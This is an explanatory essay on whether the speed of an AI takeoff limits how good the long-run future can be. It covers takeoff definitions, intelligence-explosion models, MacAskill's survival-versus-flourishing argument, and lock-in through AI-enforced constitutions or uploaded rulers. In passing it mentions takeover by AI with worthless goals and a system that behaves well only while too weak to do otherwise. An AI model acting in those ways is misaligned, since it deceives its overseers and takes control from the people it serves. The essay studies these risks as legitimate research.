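# Does the speed of AI takeoff limit how good the long-run future can be?

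## What does it mean for takeoff speed to lower a ceiling?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. People who write about takeoff speed mostly worry about disaster. They ask how much warning there would be and whether anyone could control systems far more capable than themselves. A less familiar worry is that an abrupt transition to superintelligence might permanently rule out the best futures even if everyone survives it. This idea has no standard statement. The arguments for and against it come from work on political lock-in, moral reflection, personal identity, competition and timing, much of which was about other questions.

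Suppose AI systems go from matching human scientists to surpassing all of humanity in a month in one scenario, and in thirty years in another. Both transitions avoid catastrophe and end with the same technology. Could the best future still possible after the fast transition be worse than the best one still possible after the slow transition?

It isn't obvious how a faster takeoff could lower the ceiling on how good the future can be. Anything people could build by the end of a thirty-year transition, they could presumably also build after a one-month transition, and sooner. If they want thirty years to think, they can take them afterwards. Speed lowers the ceiling only if the short transition settles something that nobody can later reopen, or the long one supplies something that nobody can add later. Whether either is the case depends a good deal on what "speed" and "still open" mean.

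### What counts as fast

The simplest way to measure takeoff speed is by how long the takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Kokotajlo quotes these ranges in a short study for the research group AI Impacts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers who compared fast and slow takeoffs in 2014, called a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. The one-month transition is therefore moderate for Bostrom and fast for them, but the label doesn't matter as long as the duration is stated.

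Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year (and, similarly, over eight years before it doubles within two). Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the modern world economy has ever grown, so even a "slow" takeoff would be a very strange time to live through. Kokotajlo checked the test against estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found two apparent exceptions to the slow pattern. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without an earlier doubling within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the figures for that period are sparse.

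World output is a late and partial sign of what AI can do. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and points out that AI could improve steadily for years but barely affect the total until it was close to transformative. A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, takes the simplest case, which assumes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, because the sum goes from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output had risen from almost nothing to 100 per cent of human output. Together with a little human growth, that had already doubled the total once, so the takeoff just about counts as slow.

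If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling before it. In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff on his own test from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent, with almost all of the probability on cases near the boundary. That estimate is old, from a time when he guessed that such systems earned billions of dollars a year.

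Takeoff speed is also separate from the start date. A takeoff could start in 2028 and last thirty years, or start in 2060 and last a month. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suspects that confusion between speed and timing explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. Many people who aren't very worried, she says, expect human-level AI soon but expect it to take a very long time to transform the world. She adds that speed and timing are probably somewhat correlated, since a world with a slow takeoff is likely to reach fully automated science later.

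A short takeoff also doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose face rises continuously but is still steep. The post reports a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which takeoff is both smooth and short. AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly exceeds human ability within another year. People have often said "slow" when they meant "smooth", a usage criticised in another forum post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Its author weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time than abrupt ones.

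Another measure of takeoff speed is the pace of change that people experience. Cotra proposes to track this through physical technology, by asking how many years of progress, at the old human rate, fields like batteries, materials and robotics make per calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. On the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while the physical world hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months, weeks or days. People outside the AI companies would notice little until that technology arrived. On the so-called slow view, the feedback loop driving takeoff also needs automated factories and chip production, so the physical signs come earlier and takeoff takes years. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), suggests that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture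 than one big step.

Different arguments depend on different kinds of speed. Calendar time matters if the problem with a fast takeoff is that people lock in their institutions before they have thought enough. But if the problem is that people's new lives break too sharply from their old ones, a thirty-year takeoff in which the way people live changed only in the last month could have the same problem. A transition is abrupt when ability or ways of living change by a large step with few stages in between.

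### The ceilings and the share

"How good the future can be" is also ambiguous. It could mean what physics allows, what remains possible after the transition, or what people will probably achieve. The names used below for these quantities are not standard, and neither are the exact boundaries between them.

The physical ceiling is the value of the best use of all the resources a civilisation could ever reach. For a rough sense of scale, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and that growth beyond it would be slow. Takeoff speed hardly changes this ceiling, because a delay of thirty years is tiny next to the lifetimes of stars, and the stars are the same whether the machines that could reach them took a month or a generation to develop.

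The attainable ceiling is the value of the best future still open after the transition, as a fraction of the physical ceiling. Suppose that in the first weeks after a takeoff, the great powers sign a treaty that leaves half of all reachable stars empty forever, and hand its enforcement to machines that nobody can switch off. The physical ceiling is unchanged, because the stars still exist. But if value is proportional to the number of stars in use, which is far from certain, the attainable ceiling has dropped to one half.

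The expected share is the fraction of the attainable ceiling that civilisation can be expected to achieve if it survives. In a version of the example without the treaty, people spread to every star but settle, out of complacency, for a pleasant and mediocre way of life worth a fifth of the best one. Right up to the end there was a real chance that they would do better, so the attainable ceiling stays at one, while the expected share is somewhere near a fifth.

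A workable standard is to count a future as still open if it has at least one chance in a thousand, as judged by a well-informed observer just after the transition who knows who holds power, what they want and how easily anyone could change course. If a future were closed only when it was strictly impossible, almost no takeoff, however fast, would lower the ceiling, because some freak sequence of events could nearly always still lead to the best future. A fifty per cent threshold would be too high, because it would rule out any future that was merely less likely than not, and the attainable ceiling would then be no different from the typical outcome. Under the one-in-a-thousand standard, good futures remain open if a dictator might still be persuaded to change his mind, but may not if his machines will carry out his present wishes for ever.

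Let V be the value of the long-run future as a fraction of the physical ceiling, given survival. The attainable ceiling C is the highest value that V has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching or exceeding. The expected share S is the average of V divided by C, so the average value of the future, given survival, is C × S.

The threshold applies to levels of value rather than to particular futures, since any future described in enough detail is wildly improbable. It is also a convention, and it can mislead when probabilities are close to it. If a slow transition would give the best futures one chance in five and a fast one would give them one in fifty, the fast transition would be a terrible loss, but on this definition the ceiling would stay the same and the expected share would fall. If the chance drops from one in five to one in a million, the ceiling has fallen on any sensible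 threshold.

A lower ceiling also doesn't have to mean a lower average value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast transition leaves C at 0.6 and S at 0.3, for an average value of 0.18, while a slow one leaves C at 0.9 and S at 0.15, for an average of 0.135. The fast transition has the lower ceiling but the higher average, so the claim that speed lowers the ceiling and the claim that speed is bad overall need separate arguments.

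### The familiar case for a slow takeoff

Most people who want a slow takeoff want it for safety, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out the reasons early. At present, nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, safety researchers would have some time to work with a much clearer view of the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread once the problem was visibly imminent. Society might then support safety work as much as it supports work on climate change, or more, and the total might come to hundreds of times everything done before.

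Cotton-Barratt and Ord's remaining reason is that a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, so many parties would probably end up with powerful AI. They aren't sure that this is good overall, but they think it would keep something closer to the existing balance of power, at least for a while. It would also make the world less dependent on any single system, including one that behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. They conclude that anyone who can influence takeoff speed should generally push for a slow takeoff, while technical researchers should prepare for a fast one, because so little other work would get done in that case that each extra piece would matter more.

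Most of this argument no longer applies if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Better-informed safety work is valuable mainly because it prevents disaster, and if a one-month transition avoided disaster, then evidently enough of that work was done, or people were lucky. The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes survival (the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future) from flourishing (how good the future is if that is avoided). Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case is mostly about survival.

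Some of it does carry over. If the public has years to worry about AI, it also has time to think about what it wants from AI, and the spread of power affects who decides what comes next even if everybody lives. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and similarly mixed list of what rapid progress changes. One item, less time for safeguards against misaligned AI, affects survival. The paper also lists institutions that lag behind the technology, elites who use a temporary surge of power to capture those institutions, and a single company or government that gets far ahead of everyone else. A civilisation could survive these last three, but the best future still open to it might be worse.

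Comparing the survivors of fast takeoffs with the survivors of slow ones can mislead. Perhaps only unusually lucky or well-run civilisations survive a one-month takeoff. They might then have better prospects, on average, than the survivors of slower takeoffs, even though speed did nothing to improve those prospects. To test whether speed lowers the ceiling, we have to consider a single civilisation, keep its people, its institutions and the safety of its AI the same, and vary only how long the takeoff lasts.

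### How likely is a fast takeoff?

The question matters only if something like the one-month transition could happen. The underlying trends are steep. Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates from roughly the past decade. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. The product is a little over eleven, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. How much more capable AI would become is much less clear. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in ability, and if each further gain takes exponentially more compute, progress would be slow.

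A steady trend, even a steep one, doesn't produce a takeoff in a month. That probably requires AI to speed up AI research and so its own improvement, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion when it runs very fast. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. In their model, three numbers must multiply to more than one: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort increases with more capable AI, and how much capability increases with better algorithms. A value of 2 means that a 1 per cent rise in the cause brings a 2 per cent rise in the effect.

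They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research roughly 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is 9 per cent. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, the company's AI model, and they spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the real figure lower than 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they think the return has been rising.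 They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also note that shortages of computing power and data, a lack of remaining easy improvements, and political resistance could counteract this rise. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They conclude that the loop is not sustaining itself now but might do so in the near future.

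In Ord's mathematics, whether growth becomes explosive depends on the returns over the whole course of improvement, so measuring them over one stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He also argues that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, shrinks towards zero. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. This won't happen in reality, because training runs and building chip factories take some minimum time.

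Ord finds another shape more plausible, in which growth speeds up until research runs at machine pace, continues for a while as a very steep exponential, and then levels off. Progress could still be fast without a runaway. If AI made AI research ten times faster, every year would bring a decade of progress.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that takeoff would even have a steep part. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. His example is Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence and doesn't have it. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept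 up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, only by adding much more labour and money, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold. This is a problem for Bostrom, who cites roughly the same record as progress under constant effort.

Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Energy, materials and the laws of physics impose limits too. Thorstad's last point is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in things like chess ratings.

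The chess argument is weaker than it looks because, as Ord explains, Elo, the usual chess rating, is a logarithm of playing strength. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and nobody knows which scale is the natural one for intelligence. The arguments from harder ideas and from bottlenecks are stronger, and the same considerations appear in Cunningham and colleagues' model. But Thorstad's paper predates the evidence of 2025 and 2026, and it argues against a very strong claim. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge. Nearly everything he says is compatible with ten years of progress happening in one, which might be too fast for a parliament to keep up with.

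*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, finds that forecasters with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The report identifies the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. Based on measurements so far, a takeoff of minutes or days looks unlikely, mainly because training runs and chip-making take time. A takeoff of a few years looks quite possible. A takeoff of a month seems less likely, but the measurements are far too rough to rule it out.

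## How much value can be lost without a catastrophe?

If all the futures in which people survive were about equally good, takeoff speed could affect the long run only by changing the chance of survival. The worry that a fast takeoff limits how good the future can be therefore depends on surviving futures differing greatly in value. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that they do, and that the future we should expect is only a small fraction as good as the best.

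### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill multiplies survival, the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, by flourishing. On his scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. In a supplement to the essays, MacAskill and Philip Trammell call a future near-worthless if its value is within 0.001 of zero. A takeover by AI with worthless goals would lead to such a future even if some humans lived on.

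MacAskill thinks survival is more than 80 per cent likely and puts flourishing, the average value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one, below 10 per cent. With 80 and 10 per cent, the future is worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one on average. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. If p is the chance of survival and F is flourishing, the second gain is p(1 − F) / ((1 − p)F) times the first, so it is larger whenever p is greater than F. It is 9,801 times as large if survival is 99 per cent likely and flourishing is 1 per cent, but only about 1.9 times as large if they are 65 and 50 per cent.

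These figures are judgements. The one for survival can at least be compared with some forecasts, while the one for flourishing rests on philosophical argument. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's short introduction to the essays, cites a 4 per cent risk of extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1 per cent from a survey of people with strong forecasting records, and Ord's 16 per cent for existential catastrophes of all kinds. MacAskill concedes there that the argument fails for anyone who thinks doom is very likely.

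Flourishing combines the attainable ceiling with the expected share, so a value of 10 per cent could result from a low ceiling, a low share, or both. MacAskill could therefore be right about flourishing even if nothing, including takeoff speed, has lowered the ceiling.

Survival and flourishing are probably also correlated. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and flourishing of 1 per cent. Expected flourishing is 10 per cent. But if someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95 per cent likely to be badly run, and expected flourishing is only 1.9 per cent.

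### Why a rich and free society could fall short

The main argument for low flourishing comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). The paper calls a future a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 90 per cent as much as the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much.

They start from the claim that societies can make enormous moral mistakes without noticing. Since the beginnings of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and the wrong often wasn't obvious even to the victims. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery each year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. People who don't care about animals usually think something else is about as bad. A socialist might point to extreme inequality, a religious conservative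 to the loss of faith, and an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. These views can't all be right, but on each of them the present world falls far short of what it could be.

The next premise is that wealth and freedom alone wouldn't correct such mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything harmless, on a restored Earth or beyond it. This world might also contain many digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds may live far worse lives than they could have, even if few of them suffer. Giving them full rights may not be safe either, because they could multiply quickly, outvote everyone else and end up running society. That would be a terrible loss if there is something distinctively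 important about human values.

The use of space raises similar problems. If whoever reaches a star system first can keep it, a handful of people may end up owning nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share of space and can hardly trade it, much of space may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would want to leave the stars alone, which would lose almost all the possible value on views that favour filling planets with flourishing lives. People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. They might fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, or spend their resources on rich and varied lives when only bliss mattered. In all of these cases, it's possible that no one in the society would feel that something was missing.

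The argument's other two premises are that one such mistake can be enough to lose most of the value, and that a society is very unlikely to avoid all of them by accident. A great future could still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but there are plenty of aeroplanes because people set out to build them. Whether future people would aim at the best outcomes depends on moral convergence, the tendency of different agents to reach the correct values on reflection. *No Easy Eutopia* leaves that question aside.

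### Adding and multiplying

Whether one mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future depends on how the future's good features combine. Suppose that six independent things matter, say happiness, freedom, diversity, fairness, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space, and that a civilisation scores 0.7 out of 1 on each. Averaging the scores gives the civilisation a value of 0.7, while multiplying them gives 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. If the score for digital minds falls to 0.1, the average drops only to 0.6, but the product drops below 0.02.

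Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reasons to multiply the values of different goods together. A future of happy, free clones could be far from ideal because it lacks variety, and so could a future of happy, varied engineered drones because it lacks freedom. Someone whose life is going well except for severe depression may be closer to the median life than to the best ones. These examples make multiplication plausible for some goods but not for all, since an unfair division of the stars wouldn't obviously make everybody's happiness count for less.

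In their toy model, a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is 1/2ᴺ. With five factors, that is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand exceeds 0.48. If 1 is the physical ceiling and 0.48 is the attainable ceiling, the expected value is about 6.5% of what is attainable.

In the model, a fast transition could lower the attainable ceiling without changing the average. Suppose it permanently fixes one of the five factors at 0.5 and leaves the other four open. The average future is still worth about 0.03, because that factor already averaged 0.5. But the attainable ceiling drops from 0.48 to about 0.33, because civilisation can no longer score above 0.5 on that factor, whether by luck or by wisdom.

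*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review on an online forum, objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one where suffering wildlife spreads across the universe. That is a fair criticism of the model. Including such futures would lower the average but needn't affect the ceiling. The review also points out that the average future would be worth almost nothing if there were hundreds of factors.

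Carl Shulman draws a different lesson in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay. He argues that if value is that fragile, many other factors will still be wrong whatever anyone fixes, and the result will be a tiny fraction of the best. He thinks far more is at stake in worlds where greater wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining systematically lead people to get things right, so it matters most to avoid disrupting those. MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but maybe not if there are five.

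The very low averages depend on the factors being independent as much as on how many there are, and independence is unlikely to hold exactly. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about space too. If the five factors in the toy model always rose and fell together, the average would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though each factor's own average would stay the same. Moorhouse makes the same general point in reply to Shulman.

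### What if more isn't much better?

The treaty that leaves half of all reachable stars empty halves the ceiling only if value is linear, meaning proportional to the resources that people put to good use. Linear views are extremely demanding. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, even a society that filled every galaxy would have to put most of the resources to something close to their best use.

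On a bounded view, value can't rise above some maximum, and extra resources add less and less as value approaches it. If the maximum is low enough, a common-sense utopia around a single star might nearly reach it, and the treaty would cause almost no loss of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is true of few bounded views. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is nearly a straight line, so in practice the view is roughly linear.

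The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. Suppose it has separate but symmetrical limits for each, and one star system of good things is enough to get more than halfway to the limit for goods. One star system of bad things is then enough to get more than halfway to the limit for bads, so a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would lose over half its value if just one of those star systems were filled with suffering.

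A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is much easier to satisfy, but it oddly implies that a future with a million galaxies of bad things and just enough good things to cancel them would be no better than extinction, and that adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. OscarD, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and said that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a view, but he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good, because the worst futures could be much more bad than the best ones are good.

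It is reasonable to reject a view for its odd consequences, but linear views have odd consequences too. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction as the alternative, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that forgiving views are hard to state well. This is some evidence against forgiving views, though perhaps not enough to outweigh how plausible most people find them.

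### Who has to benefit?

Empty galaxies are an enormous loss on the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse only if they are better or worse for particular people. Someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything, so on the simplest versions of this view the empty galaxies are no loss. Mistreating digital minds still matters if they exist and have interests, because it is bad for them. Futures without a catastrophe can therefore still differ in value on this view, but mainly in how well their inhabitants live.

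Fast and slow takeoffs would probably lead to different people existing, so it is hard to name anyone for whom the worse future is worse. Person-affecting views that count a future as worse only if it is worse for someone may therefore give no reason to prefer either path for the sake of the distant future.

Moral realists believe there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. MacAskill usually writes in realist terms but says the argument doesn't require realism. An anti-realist can define the best future as whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection. But the conclusion changes if ideal reflection would lead people to different preferences. The same future could then be close to the best by one person's standards and mediocre by another's, and there would be no single limit on the future's value for a fast transition to lower.

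### Is common-sense utopia close to the best?

Although most people would probably be delighted with common-sense utopia and doubt that much was missing, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it falls far short of the best feasible future. They measure value by gambles, so if common-sense utopia is worth less than a tenth of the best feasible future, a 10 per cent chance of the best and a 90 per cent chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. They admit that their own intuitions favour the certain utopia.

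They reply that these intuitions are unreliable because people are bad at grasping scale and tend to notice what an ideal lacks only once they get near it. MacAskill's example is Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty. A peasant then would probably think that rich countries today had achieved it, but people who live in them can easily see how much is still wrong. They also reply that a gamble can be better even if no one is entitled to take it on other people's behalf. These are reasons the intuitions could be mistaken, but they don't show that the intuitions are mistaken.

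Dividing one's confidence between theories doesn't settle the matter either. In the essay's example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it should matter more on the unbounded one. They compare a cautious plan, which leads to common-sense utopia 90 per cent of the time, with an ambitious one that has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The cautious plan is much better, slightly better or much worse, depending on how they put the theories on a common scale.

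A deeper objection is that "best" may have no definite meaning. Scoring futures from 0 to 1 requires that any two can be compared, which Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge is a substantive assumption. A future with a few very long, deep lives might be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one with many short, happy lives. There would then be no exact fraction to calculate. But someone who can't rank those two futures could still be sure that both are much better than one in which most minds spend their lives as property.

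A future can also score low and still be good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren, because it could be vastly better than today's world, with real joy and freedom.

### Is the future all or nothing?

Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of potential. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against it. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If a future with neither the bioweapon risk nor the government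 has a value of 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet someone following Maxipok would still choose the government.

The rule would make more sense if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom thought that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care.

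Another defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than almost all the others, so that any future without them is comparatively worthless. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten neutral years. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. They also point out that even if nearly all possible uses of resources are worthless, the likely ones may not be.

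The paper's more general argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. If some use their share very well and others waste it, the total value could be anywhere between zero and the maximum. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarising the paper, argues that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, good and bad regions would average out, and most surviving futures would be worth about the same. Takeoff speed would then have less effect on how good the future is. But the regions would average out only if the groups go wrong independently, and a single bad rule about digital minds, adopted before the division, could affect all of them.

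Another commenter objects that Maxipok is only a heuristic and that MacAskill and Assadi attack an implausibly strong version of it. The commenter prefers the weaker claim that most lock-ins that predictably take us away from the best outcomes leave less than a tenth of the value, and so are existential catastrophes. Counting them as catastrophes can reverse MacAskill's conclusion that flourishing is the bigger problem. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a worthless future, a 70 per cent chance of one worth 1 per cent of the best, and a 10 per cent chance of one worth 73 per cent. If only the worthless future counts as failing to survive, as on MacAskill's definition, survival is 80 per cent likely. Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, is 10 per cent of the best, and it is the bigger problem by 36 to 1. If any future worth less than a tenth of the best counts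 as a catastrophe, survival is only 10 per cent likely, flourishing is 73 per cent, and survival is the bigger problem by about 24 to 1.

So the 36-to-1 ratio alone can't show that flourishing deserves more attention than survival. But on either definition, a transition that moved civilisation from the 73 per cent future to the 1 per cent one would be a disaster even if nobody died.

The value lost to any of these mistakes also depends on how long the mistake lasts. If a civilisation survives for a billion years and mistreats its digital minds for only the first thousand, the mistake takes up a millionth of its history. Some people think that the effects of everything short of extinction, including world wars and global dictatorships, are temporary in this way. MacAskill and Assadi disagree, and think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's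 Better Futures* finds the case for lasting effects surprisingly robust but doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether they would be good or bad. If people became immortal, for instance, they might learn from their mistakes in a way that mortals never could.

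## Could a fast transition fix values and institutions too early?

A fast takeoff could limit how good the long-run future can be by making some permanent mistake much more likely. Most writing about such mistakes uses the term "lock-in".

### What lock-in means

The most useful definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas). MacAskill adopts it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world, such as who governs it or how people treat digital minds, is locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial chance after it. In global value lock-in, powerful actors might have adopted many different values beforehand, but afterwards they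 all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

This definition doesn't require anything to stay the same. If either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, that country's form of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but the world's long-run prospects could still depend on which country it was. The online article *What is lock-in?* includes some narrower definitions. Under one, a property is locked in only if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's 2021 definition requires an AI-run world order with a single highest authority whose values never change. MacAskill also rejects the idea that a locked-in society must be unable to escape, because its rulers might be able to change course but never do so.

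Lock-in rules out some futures, but it lowers the attainable ceiling only if it rules out the best ones. A lock-in that made every kind of dictatorship impossible but left the best futures open wouldn't lower the ceiling, and it would probably raise the expected share.

### What technology allows and what speed adds

MacAskill answers the obvious objection to lock-in, that nothing has ever lasted, by arguing that history's upheavals have causes that could stop. Rulers die, their heirs don't share all their values, and their institutions drift away from the founders' aims. Inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign enemies upset rulers' plans. History could be unpredictable for a long time and still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it lands in a slot.

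AI could remove many of these causes of change, but mostly it could do so after a slow takeoff as well as a fast one. MacAskill doesn't separate the effects of speed from what the technology makes possible at any speed, but the two can be separated in his examples.

His first example is a constitution that AI enforces. A dominant power trains an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then puts this AI in charge of the state, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AI in disputes. It stores copies of the AI in many places. Working copies may drift as they learn, so officials can reload the original from time to time and check the copies against it, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant. A single country could do this within its borders, and two countries could bind each other by treaty if each could verify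 what the other's military AI was built to obey.

A thirty-year takeoff would lead to the same technology, perhaps in a more dependable form, because methods for checking an AI's goals would have had longer to mature. But the speed of takeoff affects what the constitution says. After a one-month takeoff, its drafters would have only the political ideas of the month before. After thirty years, they would have watched AI take part in government, lived with some digital minds, and had the chance to see which of their early rules worked badly.

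Indefinite lifespans are another route to lock-in. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar but milder effect. The speed of takeoff affects which rulers are in power when these technologies arrive. A leader who is 65 when takeoff begins will probably still be in office at the end of a one-month takeoff, but will probably have died or retired by the end of a thirty-year one, unless life-extending treatments arrive early. The slower takeoff allows at least one more change of leadership, although the new leaders may be no better.

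People could also make their values last by designing their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those minds want. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who designed his citizens to admire him wouldn't need to spy on them. Values could become fixed without a dictator too. Max Planck thought science advances as new generations accept ideas that their elders never would. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designs its children to agree with it would lose this source of progress. A thirty-year transition would give roughly one more generation time to grow up and argue with its parents before that happened, but a one-month transition wouldn't.

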